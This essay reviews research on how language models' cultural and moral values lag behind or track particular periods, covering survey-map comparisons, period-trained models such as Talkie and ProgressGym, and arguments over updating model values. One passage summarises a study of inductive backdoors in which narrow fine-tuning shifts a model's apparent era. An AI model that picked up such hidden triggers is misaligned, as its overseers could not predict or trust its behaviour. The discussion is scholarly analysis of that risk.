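The lag can't be negative, because no anchor can fall after a country's last survey. If the model's answer in the example misses the 2018 position in the direction of 2012, it can end up closer to the 2012 position, which gives a lag of six years. If it misses by the same amount in the opposite direction, the lag is zero, even though a fair measure would date the answer after 2018. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel out, and random error alone produces a positive average lag.

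In the example, the positions for 2012 and 2018 are 0.11 apart, so an error of 0.06 towards the past is enough to change the anchor. The models' average error is larger, between 0.15 and 0.24.

For this reason, it means little that the confidence intervals for all four lags exclude zero. A better comparison is with a model that picks one of each country's surveys at random. Of the 36 countries, 22 have three surveys and 14 have four, so a random choice would hit the latest survey in about 11 countries and lag by an average of about 1.2 surveys, or roughly eight years. Claude's average lag was 0.97 surveys (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.25), so by this measure its anchors are hard to distinguish from random choices. GPT-5.5's interval ends almost exactly at the random value. Gemini and Qwen do clearly better than chance.

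Claude may still know something about when a country held which values, but its errors are too large, compared with the changes between surveys, for the closest survey to indicate a date.

A constant bias can also make a model's description of a country look out of date. When the prompt named only the country, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 placed countries about 0.05 too far towards the traditional end of the first axis. Most countries have been moving in the other direction. A country that moves 0.13 in a decade, the minimum counted as noticeable movement, moves about 0.08 in six years. If it moves mainly along the first axis, a bias of 0.05 is enough to make even a current description fit the previous survey better.

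The second axis helps separate bias from age. Most countries have become both more secular and more self-expressive, so a description that was simply out of date should be too low on both axes. Claude and GPT-5.5 are too low on the first and too high on the second, by 0.04 and 0.09. Qwen is too high on both, by 0.07 and 0.12. Old knowledge alone can't explain these errors.

Qwen's result also shows that a model can have a short lag and still be inaccurate. Its errors are the largest of the four models, but they tend to lie in the direction countries have been moving. This pushes its answers towards and beyond the latest surveys, and the measure counts any answer beyond the latest survey as a lag of zero.

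Claude also spreads countries only 65% as widely along the first axis as the surveys do. Pulling countries towards the middle would make a secular country look like its less secular past, regardless of how old the model's information is.

Daryani and colleagues don't report the simple check of subtracting each model's average bias before looking for the closest survey. Researchers could also add random errors as large as the model's to the latest survey and see how much lag appears.

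The latest survey is from 2017 in the United States and 2023 in India. A lag of zero for the United States therefore means only that the model's description fits 2017 better than 2011, 2006 or 1999. A model that described Americans exactly as they are in 2026 would probably also have a lag of zero. If a country has moved back towards older values since its last survey, a correct description of it today could seem out of date. The true lag behind the present might be longer or shorter than the published one. The next wave, which the WVS has yet to release, should help to settle this.

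### What naming the latest year does

Naming the year of the latest survey brought the models' answers almost no closer to that survey. Averaged over countries, the change ranged from a 0.005 increase in distance for Claude to a 0.009 decrease for GPT-5.5, whose remaining error was about 0.18. Naming the year should have helped if a model's description really is seven years old and the model also holds newer information.

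A small effect is unsurprising, because prompts with no year and prompts with a recent year refer to nearly the same period. But adding the year also didn't remove the biases. GPT-5.5 placed countries 0.085 too far towards self-expression without the year and 0.073 with it, while Claude's figure rose from 0.043 to 0.052. Most of the error may have little to do with time. Or the models may have the right information about each year but not use it when the prompt includes a date, a possibility that Daryani and colleagues leave open.

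### Movement, timing and reversals

Naming a year in the prompt has some effect when the years are far apart. Daryani and colleagues asked models about each country in each of its survey years, then compared the country's path across the map in the models' answers with its real path. From the first survey to the last, the models moved 83% to 92% of the 36 countries in a direction within 90 degrees of the real one, and 50% to 69% in a direction within 45 degrees.

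The models understated how much countries changed, most clearly in the ten that followed a fairly straight path, such as Germany, Brazil and Turkey. The median movement in these countries ranged from 0.45 of the real amount for Claude to 0.68 for Qwen. But the four countries that had hardly changed moved more in the models' answers than in the surveys. Both errors would be expected if a model applied a mild general trend to every country, or if its estimates were conservative because of uncertainty about how much a particular country had changed.

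Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values during this period, so a model could get the direction right without any information about a country's own history. To test for this, the researchers compared each step in the model's path with the country's real step between the same two surveys. Their score was the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Then they shuffled the model's steps, so that its change from 2005 to 2012, for example, was compared with the real change from 2012 to 2017. Shuffling keeps the general trend but removes the timing, so the score should fall if the model's steps reflect when the country changed.

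The table shows how much higher the average cosine was with the steps in the right order, along with the other results on change.

| Model | Share of real movement, 10 countries | Gain from correct order, 36 countries | Gain from correct order, 14 countries with four surveys | Reversals reproduced, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1 |
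| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0 |

Gemini gets some of the timing right. Its gain was clearly above zero in every version of the test, including one that left out nine countries with incomplete questions. Claude's gain was only just above zero across the full set of 36 countries, and GPT-5.5's was clearly positive only for countries with four surveys. The test is weak for countries with three surveys because the two steps between surveys can only be swapped. Qwen moved countries furthest but showed no sign of getting the timing right, so the amount of movement is a poor guide to historical knowledge.

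Reversals are a harder test, because a general trend can't produce them. Six countries reversed direction on the map: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The researchers checked each candidate against a second set of value scores and rejected a seventh, Vietnam, on that basis. They counted a model as reproducing a reversal if its path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and the two steps around the turn covered at least half the real distance.

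The models reproduced a country's reversal in four of 24 cases: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned at the right moment but covered only 19% of the distance. Without the distance requirement, seven of the 24 cases had sharp turns. Steps in random directions would turn that sharply in a third of cases, or eight of 24, so even the successes are weak evidence that a model has learned these reversals.

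### One question at a time

A map position can hide changes in individual answers, because one may become more traditional while another becomes more secular. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models with surveys one question at a time. It uses 10,360 pairs, each made up of one country's answers to one question in an older and a newer year. The pairs come from the WVS and a similar project, the International Social Survey Programme, and cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

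The measure of change is the Wasserstein distance, which adds up how far people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one year's answers into the other's. For example, people in Bangladesh rated army rule as follows.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

The share who answered "very good" rose by 12.1 points, the share who answered "fairly good" or better by 32.2, and the share who answered "fairly bad" or better by about 31.3. These add up to 75.6 points, or 0.756, and dividing by three, the number of steps between the four answers, gives a distance of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saha and colleagues call a distance of 0.20 or more a very strong shift. The most common answer was "very bad" in both years, so comparing only the most common answers would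 have missed the change.

Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, predicted the survey answers for each year. In 80% to 87% of the pairs with at least a moderate change, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's survey. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of these pairs. Some predictions were identical for the two years, even in countries whose views had changed greatly. When the models predicted a large change, they usually got its direction right but underestimated its size, as they had on the map.

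When opinion shifted strongly, the models predicted the right direction in 82% to 94% of cases on family and priorities in life, but in only about half of cases on democracy and social inequality. Opinion on family life has mostly followed the broad trend towards self-expression, while opinion on democracy can move either way. This would explain the difference if the models rely on a general trend, but the study doesn't test this.

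With no year in the prompt, the models' predictions were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. As evidence of a lag, this figure has the same weakness as the implicit anchor. Random choice would pick the newest survey half the time for a question with two surveys, and a third of the time for a question with three. The figure also includes questions on which opinion hardly changed, where tiny errors determine which survey is closest.

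The study gives better evidence on naming a year, because it tests older years as well as recent ones. Depending on the model, adding a year made between 20% and 44% of predictions more accurate and a similar share less accurate, so the average gain was around zero. But where values had shifted very strongly, naming the older year helped all six models on average, so the models can make some use of a date in those cases.

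The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of naming a date. For each model, Saha and colleagues kept only the three quarters of question-country pairs where its undated answer came closest to at least one survey. They did this to exclude subjects the model knew little about, but it also favored pairs where the undated answer was close by chance, an advantage the dated answers didn't have.

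### Giving a model more than a year

Larger models may not solve the problem quickly. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most predictions of opinion in wave 7 of the World Values Survey improved rapidly as models grew, but predictions of people's answers in a later wave of an American survey from their earlier answers improved more slowly. The American task follows individuals rather than countries, so the result is only indirect evidence about national values.

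Another approach is to put past survey results into the prompt. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) grouped WVS respondents in China and the United States by sex, age, education and income, and asked models to predict each group's most common answer in wave 7. Given only the year and a description of the group, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 59.8 out of 100 for the Chinese groups. Fine-tuning on earlier waves and adding the group's previous answer to the prompt raised the score to 71.2. Adding the likely effects of three relevant news events raised it to 81.8.

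It is hard to tell how much of this reflects knowledge of change. A program that repeated each group's previous answer might also do well, and the main comparison doesn't include one. Saha and colleagues found that even where opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of their pairs. The models are also newer than wave 7 and may have been trained on its results. Well-matched events did seem to help, however. In a version without fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B scored 72.2 for the Chinese groups with such events, 67.3 with none and 49.6 with three chosen at random.

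Training on dated survey answers is a more direct method. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on a large collection of opinion surveys also became better at predicting answers in survey waves left out of the training data. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) gives the model a separate input for the survey period, a list of numbers that training adjusts to capture what distinguishes each period's answers. The researchers used the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, hiding the answers to a question in some years and having the model predict them. The model performed strongly, including on questions that other pollsters had asked in years when the General Social Survey had not, and it could trace the rise in support for same-sex marriage. It learns about each period from thousands of answers that people gave at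 the time, whereas a model that only sees "in 2006" in a prompt has to rely on whatever its pretraining text connected with that year.

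## Do a model's values follow when it is trained on one period's text?

A model's values largely follow the period of its training text. Models trained on old text express moral views that differ sharply from those of current models, and some reproduce the prejudices of their period. But no study has yet shown that such a model's views match what people of the time believed. Gallup's opinion polls began only in 1935, so for earlier periods researchers have had to rely on indirect checks.

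### Twelve moral questions for Talkie

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared the moral verdicts of GPT-5.5 with those of Talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931. They took their questions from old surveys so they could later compare Talkie's verdicts with real public opinion.

The team started with about 420 questions, including many that Gallup first asked between 1935 and 1969, and 44 more from the General Social Survey (GSS). Each question had to call for a moral judgement, which ruled out one about whether smoking causes lung cancer. It also had to make sense both in 1930 and today, so Gallup's 1936 question about "the birth control movement" became one about married couples limiting the number of their children. The wording couldn't include a term like "wrong", because the verdict had to come from the model. Of the 41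 questions that passed, the team used twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the GSS. These cover subjects such as the death penalty, abortion, euthanasia, same-sex relations and women in high political office.

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence. One, for example, describes a married woman taking a paying job although her husband can support the household, and stops before the verdict. They had each model complete each sentence 25 times, with a reason, and gave priority to its most common position. Talkie completed the sentence about hitting a misbehaving child with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and the one about marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

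Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. They would probably agree more often on moral questions in general, because the team looked for contested subjects and took the four GSS questions from a list of those on which American opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also gave no position in 94 of its first 300 completions, so the researchers restricted it to a choice between two.

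The two models also differ in size and post-training, so the date of the text may not account for the whole difference. Yakura and colleagues suggest a better comparison, which they have not yet made, with the version of Talkie that has the same design but was trained on modern web text.

It is also unclear which version of Talkie gave these verdicts. One appendix says the model has no instruction tuning, but another calls the system in the experiment instruction-tuned. This matters because Talkie's developers trained its chat version towards answers that a modern Claude model preferred, which could also have changed its moral judgements.

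### Why the verdicts are not opinion in 1930

After choosing the verdicts, the team compared them with the oldest available survey result for each of the eight Gallup questions. Talkie's verdict was on the same side as the public's in five of the eight. The abortion question had asked about a specific case in 1962, while the new sentence was general. Without that question, the count was five of seven.

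This is weak support, because a model picking sides by coin toss would match at least five of eight questions 36% of the time, and at least five of seven 23% of the time. The mismatches aren't strong evidence against Talkie either, since opinion may have changed between 1930 and the first survey. For this reason, Yakura and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence about the model's "voice" rather than a test against opinion from its own time. They describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and others preserved.

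In the main experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral verdicts. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. This shows that talking to Talkie can change someone's view of the past, but not that the new view is more accurate.

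Talkie's values could also be older than 1930, which is only the latest date they could come from. The historian Benjamin Breen reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked about the US president, Talkie once replied that James Buchanan held the office and that Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him.

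Breen attributes some of this to the etiquette manuals in Talkie's post-training, including one from 1859, and finds its chat persona more late Victorian than 1920s. Prompts with more modern wording brought out later material. The model's answer about married women's work could therefore reflect the attitudes of 1860, 1925 or a mixture, and the question's wording might affect which. Asking the twelve questions with different dates attached would be a simple way to find out.

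### Nine centuries of Llama 3

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to follow moral change over a much longer period by making a series of models for the 13th to the 21st centuries. They were concerned that AI systems could entrench today's moral mistakes, and wanted historical models for testing ways of keeping up with moral progress.

The team started with Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and further trained a separate copy of each size for each century, using only that century's text. This produced 18 models. The text totals 38 gigabytes and dates from 1221 to 2022. To teach the models to follow instructions without adding modern opinions, the team used about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had classified as value-neutral and not tied to any period.

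The team measured the models' values with 5,104 multiple-choice questions, based on 1,868 from existing research questionnaires. One asks whether a student who has missed an assignment should accept the situation or invent a family tragedy. Another asks how to interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe, with "further evidence of God's purposeful creation" among the options. The team used the probabilities each model gave to the answers to score it on 19 dimensions. These cover moral rules such as not deceiving people, moral foundations such as loyalty and fairness, and worldviews ranging from traditional to postmodern.

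Qiu and colleagues compared pairs of centuries by calculating the cosine similarity of the corresponding models' scores. Worldviews were generally less similar when the centuries were further apart, but moral foundations stayed very similar throughout. They suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable through history.

There are simpler explanations for the stability. All the models started from the same Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and the further training may have changed its values only a little. Cosine similarity can also be high for models with different values when all the scores are positive. Suppose one model scores 0.7 for loyalty, 0.5 for fairness and 0.6 for care, and another scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. They rank loyalty and fairness in opposite orders, yet their similarity is 0.96 out of 1.

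Preparing the text probably weakened the historical signal further, because the team had Mistral-7B, a modern model, clean it up and translate old English into modern English. The mix of sources is another problem. About two thirds of the text by length comes from a collection of legal and administrative documents, and much of the rest is early printed books. The researchers acknowledge that these proportions may change from one century to the next, so a difference between two models could reflect a different mix of documents rather than different values.

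One sample answer suggests that much of the modern model remained. The large 13th-century model was asked about the relation between God and the King, and its answer was that the King is "often considered to be appointed by God" in "many monarchies". A medieval subject probably wouldn't put it that way, though a modern encyclopedia might. The 21st-century model's answer was that the relation depends on the culture and religion. The answers differ in the expected direction, but Qiu and colleagues conclude that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

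The project also tested whether a model could follow these changes when trained on the preferences of each century's model in turn. The best method scored 7.03 out of 8 for similarity to the models it was following. That result is hard to interpret without a score for a model that never changed, which might also have done well because the centuries' scores were so similar.

### Measuring the text itself

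Where there are no surveys, researchers can still check a model against the texts of its period. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) traced the moral associations of words such as "slavery" in dated text from 1800 to 2000, without a chatbot. Comparing Talkie's verdicts with associations like these could show whether they fit the text it was trained on, but not whether that text reflects what most people thought.

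Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate samples of their historical text for religion and four other themes, then trained a statistical model to rate the rest. The religion rating peaked in the 16th century, the time of the Reformation, and dropped sharply after the 17th. This broad pattern agrees with what historians already know, but it would be risky to rely on the details, because for the 19th and 21st centuries the statistical model predicted GPT-4's religion ratings less accurately than a constant would have.

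### An era from a few old words

A model may also begin to answer as if it were in another era after very little training. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered some unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

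Lists of bird names contain no information about telegraphs, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learned about the 19th century. If its moral views shifted in the same way, they would also come from that earlier training, and much of what a modern model has learned about the Victorians was written by later people. Its values would then be closer to a modern impression of Victorian values than to those in Victorian texts. Fine-tuning on dated material could therefore unintentionally change a model's apparent era without making it a good source on that era.

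### Whose values survive in print

A model trained on genuine period text has a different problem, because published writing favours the elite. Breen asked 70 instances of Talkie for their profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men. A surprising number lived in London, and the professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. Yakura and colleagues add that archives preserved some groups' writing better than others', and that digitisation can widen the gap.

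*What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a 2026 paper by Thierry Poibeau, argues that historical language models represent surviving archives rather than past minds or populations. It distinguishes claims about texts, about a society's discourse and about its population, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before.

The distinction is useful for a case like *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained small models on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of these models continued in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller one produced an antisemitic stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study with invented figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw,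 the larger model wrote a birth notice.

These outputs show that the training text included antisemitic writing and that a suitable prompt can bring it out, but not how many Poles agreed with it. The researchers point out that their first prompt named the topic, and they argue against suppressing such output because historians need to study it. That seems right for a research tool, though such output would be a serious fault in a public chatbot.

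*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, presents another group of period-trained models, Ranke-4B. It makes the stronger claim that models with a strict cutoff reproduce a period's "normative judgments" more reliably, but gives no figures. It also reports a warning from a workshop that these models can reproduce colonial hierarchies, because texts survive and are digitised so unevenly.

A date doesn't settle which values a model should express, even if the model draws only on published writers. The Chronologic benchmark includes a question about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A nationalist Indian historian writing in 1922 stressed that Indians had introduced it themselves, while an 1882 colonial government report gave Macaulay the credit. The writers' politics probably explain this disagreement better than the forty years between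 them.

Underwood and colleagues tested how much such context matters by shuffling the descriptions of writers and publications that accompany their questions. GPT-5.4's score for composing period passages and dialogue fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The shuffling changed the dates as well as the writers, so the test doesn't separate their effects. It does show that a model needs to be told whose view to express, which "1922" alone doesn't specify.

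Using different sources is a partial remedy. Breen suggests in Res Obscura that developers could post-train a model on court testimony, or build simulated people from parish records, wills and account books. These documents include many people who never published a book, although a clerk often decided what to write down.

### Training on survey answers

Surveys record ordinary people's answers directly, so they are stronger evidence of a population's values at a given date. *AI-Augmented Surveys* used 68,846 Americans' answers to 3,699 General Social Survey questions, from 33 rounds between 1972 and 2021. It hid the answers to a question in some years and predicted them. The researchers left the weights of a small language model, Alpaca-7B, unchanged and used it only to represent the wording of each question. They then trained a separate network to predict whether a person would agree, using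 that representation, a list of numbers for the year and another for the respondent.

The table gives two measures of how well the network predicted the hidden answers. The first is the chance that the network ranks a random person who agreed above a random person who disagreed, so guessing would give 0.5. The second is the average error in the predicted share of the public that agreed.

| Hidden year | Ranking individuals | Error in public opinion |
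|---|---|---|
| Between years with answers | 0.868 | 3.4 points |
| Before the first year with answers | 0.842 | 4.6 points |
| After the last year with answers | 0.852 | 4.9 points |

About half of the public opinion predictions were within three percentage points of the real figure, and 74% were within five. Removing whole groups of related questions, so that the network couldn't rely on near-duplicates, raised the average error only to 5.3 points.

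The results are good, but much of the accuracy doesn't require a language model. A simple trend line for each question did about as well when there were answers from several years. The network was more useful for questions with little history. With answers from only two years, its average error was 4.7 points, against 5.5 for the best trend line. With answers from a single year, when no trend line is possible, its error was 5.1 points. That matters because 60% of the GSS questions appear only once.

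The year contributed little to the score for ranking individuals. Shuffling the numbers that represent the years lowered the score only from 0.857 to 0.849, while shuffling those for the respondents lowered it to 0.720. The small drop doesn't show that values hardly changed, because each person took part in a particular year, so the numbers for respondents can also carry information about the period. The score also mostly reflects differences between people, and the year can't distinguish two people interviewed at the same time. A better test would measure how much shuffling the years distorts the trend in public opinion.

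For 624 combinations of question and year that the GSS had not covered, the network's predictions differed from other organisations' polls by an average of 12 points. Where the GSS had asked the same question in the same year as those polls, its own results differed from theirs by 11.2 points, so most of the error probably comes from differences between the surveys. The predicted rise in support for same-sex marriage fits other polls from 1992 on, but there were no matching polls for the two decades before that.

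The method predicted answers more accurately for people with more education and higher incomes than for people with less, and more accurately for white respondents than for racial minorities. It also depends on a survey from the time. In every hidden year, the GSS had interviewed people about other subjects, and the network had learned from those answers. It can therefore estimate how Americans in 1975 would have answered a question that nobody asked them, but it can't do the same for 1930.

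## Should a model's values track the present, and what should a date stamp record?

Developers can shift a model's default values, at least roughly, towards those of a chosen period by training it on text or survey answers from that period. Which period to choose is a moral question. There are good arguments against letting a model's values become outdated by accident, but they don't show that the newest majority view is right. A date stamp can show users where a model's values came from, but it can't determine which period's values the model should have.

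Distinguishing between describing a society and advising a person resolves much of the disagreement. Someone who asks what Indonesians think about divorce nearly always means Indonesians today, so an outdated answer is wrong. The hard question is how to advise someone who asks whether to get a divorce, because no survey can show whether the advice is good.

### The case for keeping up

Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned of "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Social movements change how people talk and think, but a model trained on earlier text keeps repeating the older, less inclusive views. If many people write and learn with such a model, those views may last longer than they otherwise would.

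*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example. Before the pandemic, people often saw remote work as unprofessional or less productive, but many industries now accept it. A model trained mainly on text from before 2020 might still advise an employee not to ask for it. Stanczak and colleagues add that researchers have worked extensively on updating models' facts but much less on updating their values.

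This is a strong argument against neglect. A model holds the 2019 view of remote work because of when people wrote its training text, not because anyone decided it should. Even someone who prefers the older view should want a better reason for the model to hold it.

Studies of models and public opinion usually target the present without justifying that choice. Daryani and colleagues point out that audits of cultural alignment compare a model with a single recent snapshot of each country. That comparison makes sense for testing whether a model describes a country accurately. But a developer who used the same score to tune a model's advice would assume that the latest average answer is also the best one.

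### Newer isn't always better

In the surveys that Saha and colleagues used, support for army rule in Bangladesh rose sharply between 1996 and 2018. A model whose values tracked public opinion there would have become more favourable to army rule. Few supporters of updating a model's values would want that. They seem to care about particular changes that they approve of, such as greater tolerance, and they need some standard other than the date to judge those changes.

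Shifts in public opinion can also reverse. Daryani and colleagues mention that several former Soviet states moved towards traditional and survival values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. An economic collapse explains why people come to care more about security, but it gives no reason to think their earlier views on tolerance were mistaken.

Religious and cultural traditions have their own ways of deciding whether a new view belongs to them. In his *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845), John Henry Newman proposed seven tests for telling a genuine development of doctrine from a corruption. They include whether the new teaching keeps the original principles and whether it follows logically from earlier teaching. A poll of Catholics measures what they believe, not whether those beliefs meet such tests, so a model that updated its account of Catholic teaching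 from the latest poll would be reporting Catholics' opinions instead of Church doctrine.

A serious objection to all this is that a developer that doesn't follow the public has to rely on its own judgement, so a few companies would choose values for a very large number of users. But following the public involves judgement too, because someone has to decide which public to ask and what to ask it. Stanczak and colleagues suggest a middle way, in which the communities that a model affects help decide its goals. They also see clashes between values as a healthy sign that people are questioning their norms. A process like this could reject a popular new view, or keep an old one, for reasons that people can examine.

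### Telling a change of mind from noise

A developer who wants to keep up with people's values has to collect their judgements more than once and interpret the differences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard interpreting them can be.

Their participants took part in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life that a transplant would add, past violent crimes and drinking habits. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

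Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers changed the order of the features and the positions of the patients each time so that people wouldn't remember the pairs. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, the features split four to four. For each person and repeated pair, the researchers calculated

stability = (times the person gave their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the pair)

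Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a stability of 0.8, so 20% of their answers differed from their usual choice. The average share of such answers ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair, and was higher for harder pairs. Someone who flipped a coin every time would average between 34% and 38%, so the share on the hardest pairs was more than half of what guessing would produce.

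These percentages count changed answers, and the study doesn't report how many people's values changed. It does report that 153 of the 404 participants were in the less stable half on both of two measures of stability, but that isn't a count of people whose values changed. The researchers divided participants at the median on each measure, which puts about half of them in the less stable group even if nearly everyone is consistent.

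The other measure compares whole sessions. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, had the models from two sessions predict that person's choices on 10,000 new pairs, and calculated

agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.6. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but only weakly so (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement probably comes from the fitting itself, since 60 answers aren't many for estimating eight feature weights.

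Unstable answers made people harder for AI models to predict. The team trained two kinds of neural network on each person's answers separately and fine-tuned GPT-2 on everyone's answers together. They then compared people in the less stable half on both measures with people in the more stable half on both. On held-out choices, one kind of personal network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The gap for GPT-2 was 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal networks for every group. When the team trained a personal network on a single session, its errors for people with the least stable answers clearly increased over later questions in three of four cases.

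The team then looked for signs of real change in how people weighed the features. People who answered the repeated pairs fairly consistently came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should probably ignore the later answers in the first case, but prefer them in the second. People who were unstable on both measures kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. They also answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose fitted models stayed similar, which suggests they thought less about each choice.

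Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell new values from noise by looking at choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons. They still argue that the instability is more than random, because it was greater when people found a choice difficult. This is weak evidence, because someone with fixed values who made small random errors would also switch most often when the options were close.

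Giving recent answers more weight makes sense when raters' values have really changed, but if the differences are noise, it wastes good data. Suppose a developer asks the same raters the same questions in January and June, and 10% of the answers differ. That many answers might have changed within two weeks. The developer could check by repeating some questions after a few days and others after several months. Only a larger difference over the longer gap would suggest that values had changed. Averaging over many people removes much of the random switching, which is why a national survey can still detect a shift in opinion, but it doesn't remove the effect of a shared cause such as tiredness.

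### When an assistant holds on to a user's past values

Tracking people's values becomes more complicated if the model also influences them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with equations and simulations. They describe a person and a personal assistant by three positions in a space of possible values. V is what the user values now, M is the assistant's picture of the user's values, and E is the set of values that works best in the user's society at the time. In the simplest case they change as follows:

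dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, w is how fast the user learns from society, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. The simulations add the influence of other people and some random exploration.

If E moves at a steady speed, the user follows at a constant distance. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the delay:

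delay = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the user is 40 steps behind society, compared with 20 steps without an assistant. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the delay to 24 steps.

The user gets little warning of this. The distance between V and M depends on λ and on the speed of social change but not on α, so a more influential assistant doesn't seem more out of touch with its user. In the model, people use an assistant less only when its picture of them is wrong. At the default settings, they would use it over 99% of the time while both they and the assistant lagged behind society. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They also prove that, under their assumptions, the combined error of the user and the assistant always rises with α.

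In a simulated sudden change, a population with weak assistant influence (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while one with strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new values. Recovery was slowest when influence was strong and updating was slow. If institutions follow what people value, users who change slowly will slow the institutions too.

A released model with fixed weights resembles an assistant with λ = 0. This is an inference from the equations, because the paper is about personal assistants that keep learning about their users. With λ = 0, the user moves at w/(α + w) times the speed of society (a third at the default settings) and falls further behind until the developer replaces the model, which is the value-lock argument in mathematical form.

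But the result follows almost directly from the assumptions that the assistant's influence can only pull the user towards the past and that E is, by definition, what serves the user best. In these equations, an assistant that discouraged someone from joining a popular campaign of persecution would count as holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical prescriptions, and they accept that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary.

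The size of α is also unknown. The paper cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months, but this doesn't show how much an assistant affects someone's values in everyday use.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that an assistant reduce its influence when the user is far from E:

dα/dt = −ηα‖V − E‖² + κ(α₀ − α)

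The first term weakens the influence in proportion to the square of the user's distance from E, and the second returns it to its normal level α₀ once the user has caught up. The assistant also has to update its picture of the user faster, or it will pull the user back toward the old picture when the influence returns. This works well in simulations. In practice, the assistant would have to measure the distance between V and E, so it would already need to know which values suit the present, and people disagree about that.

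A model whose values may be out of date should press them less strongly on users, which doesn't require knowing the right values. Replacing old defaults with the latest majority view would be worse for minorities. When Tomašev and colleagues extended the model to include values set by a developer, those values kept pulling every group towards the same centre and made subcultures less distinct.

They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person choosing rationally should give some weight to the values of their past, present and expected future selves. If he is right, an assistant should not simply adopt its user's most recent views.

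### What a date stamp should contain

No single year is right for a model's values, but users have good reason to ask which years influenced those values. An accurate date stamp needs several entries because a model acquires its knowledge and values at different stages. This table shows a stamp for an imaginary model. The stamp is an inference from the research on how models acquire dates, not an existing standard.

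| Entry | Imaginary model | Evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | June 2026 | Data records and monthly questions about new events | After training on newer text |
| Effective cutoff, by source | English Wikipedia: March 2024; news: May 2026 | Perplexity on dated versions and articles | After any further pretraining |
| Post-training feedback | February to July 2026 | Records of when raters gave their judgements | After new feedback or new instructions to raters |
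| Behaviour document | Version of May 2026 | Training records and tests of the behaviour it describes | After training on a new version |
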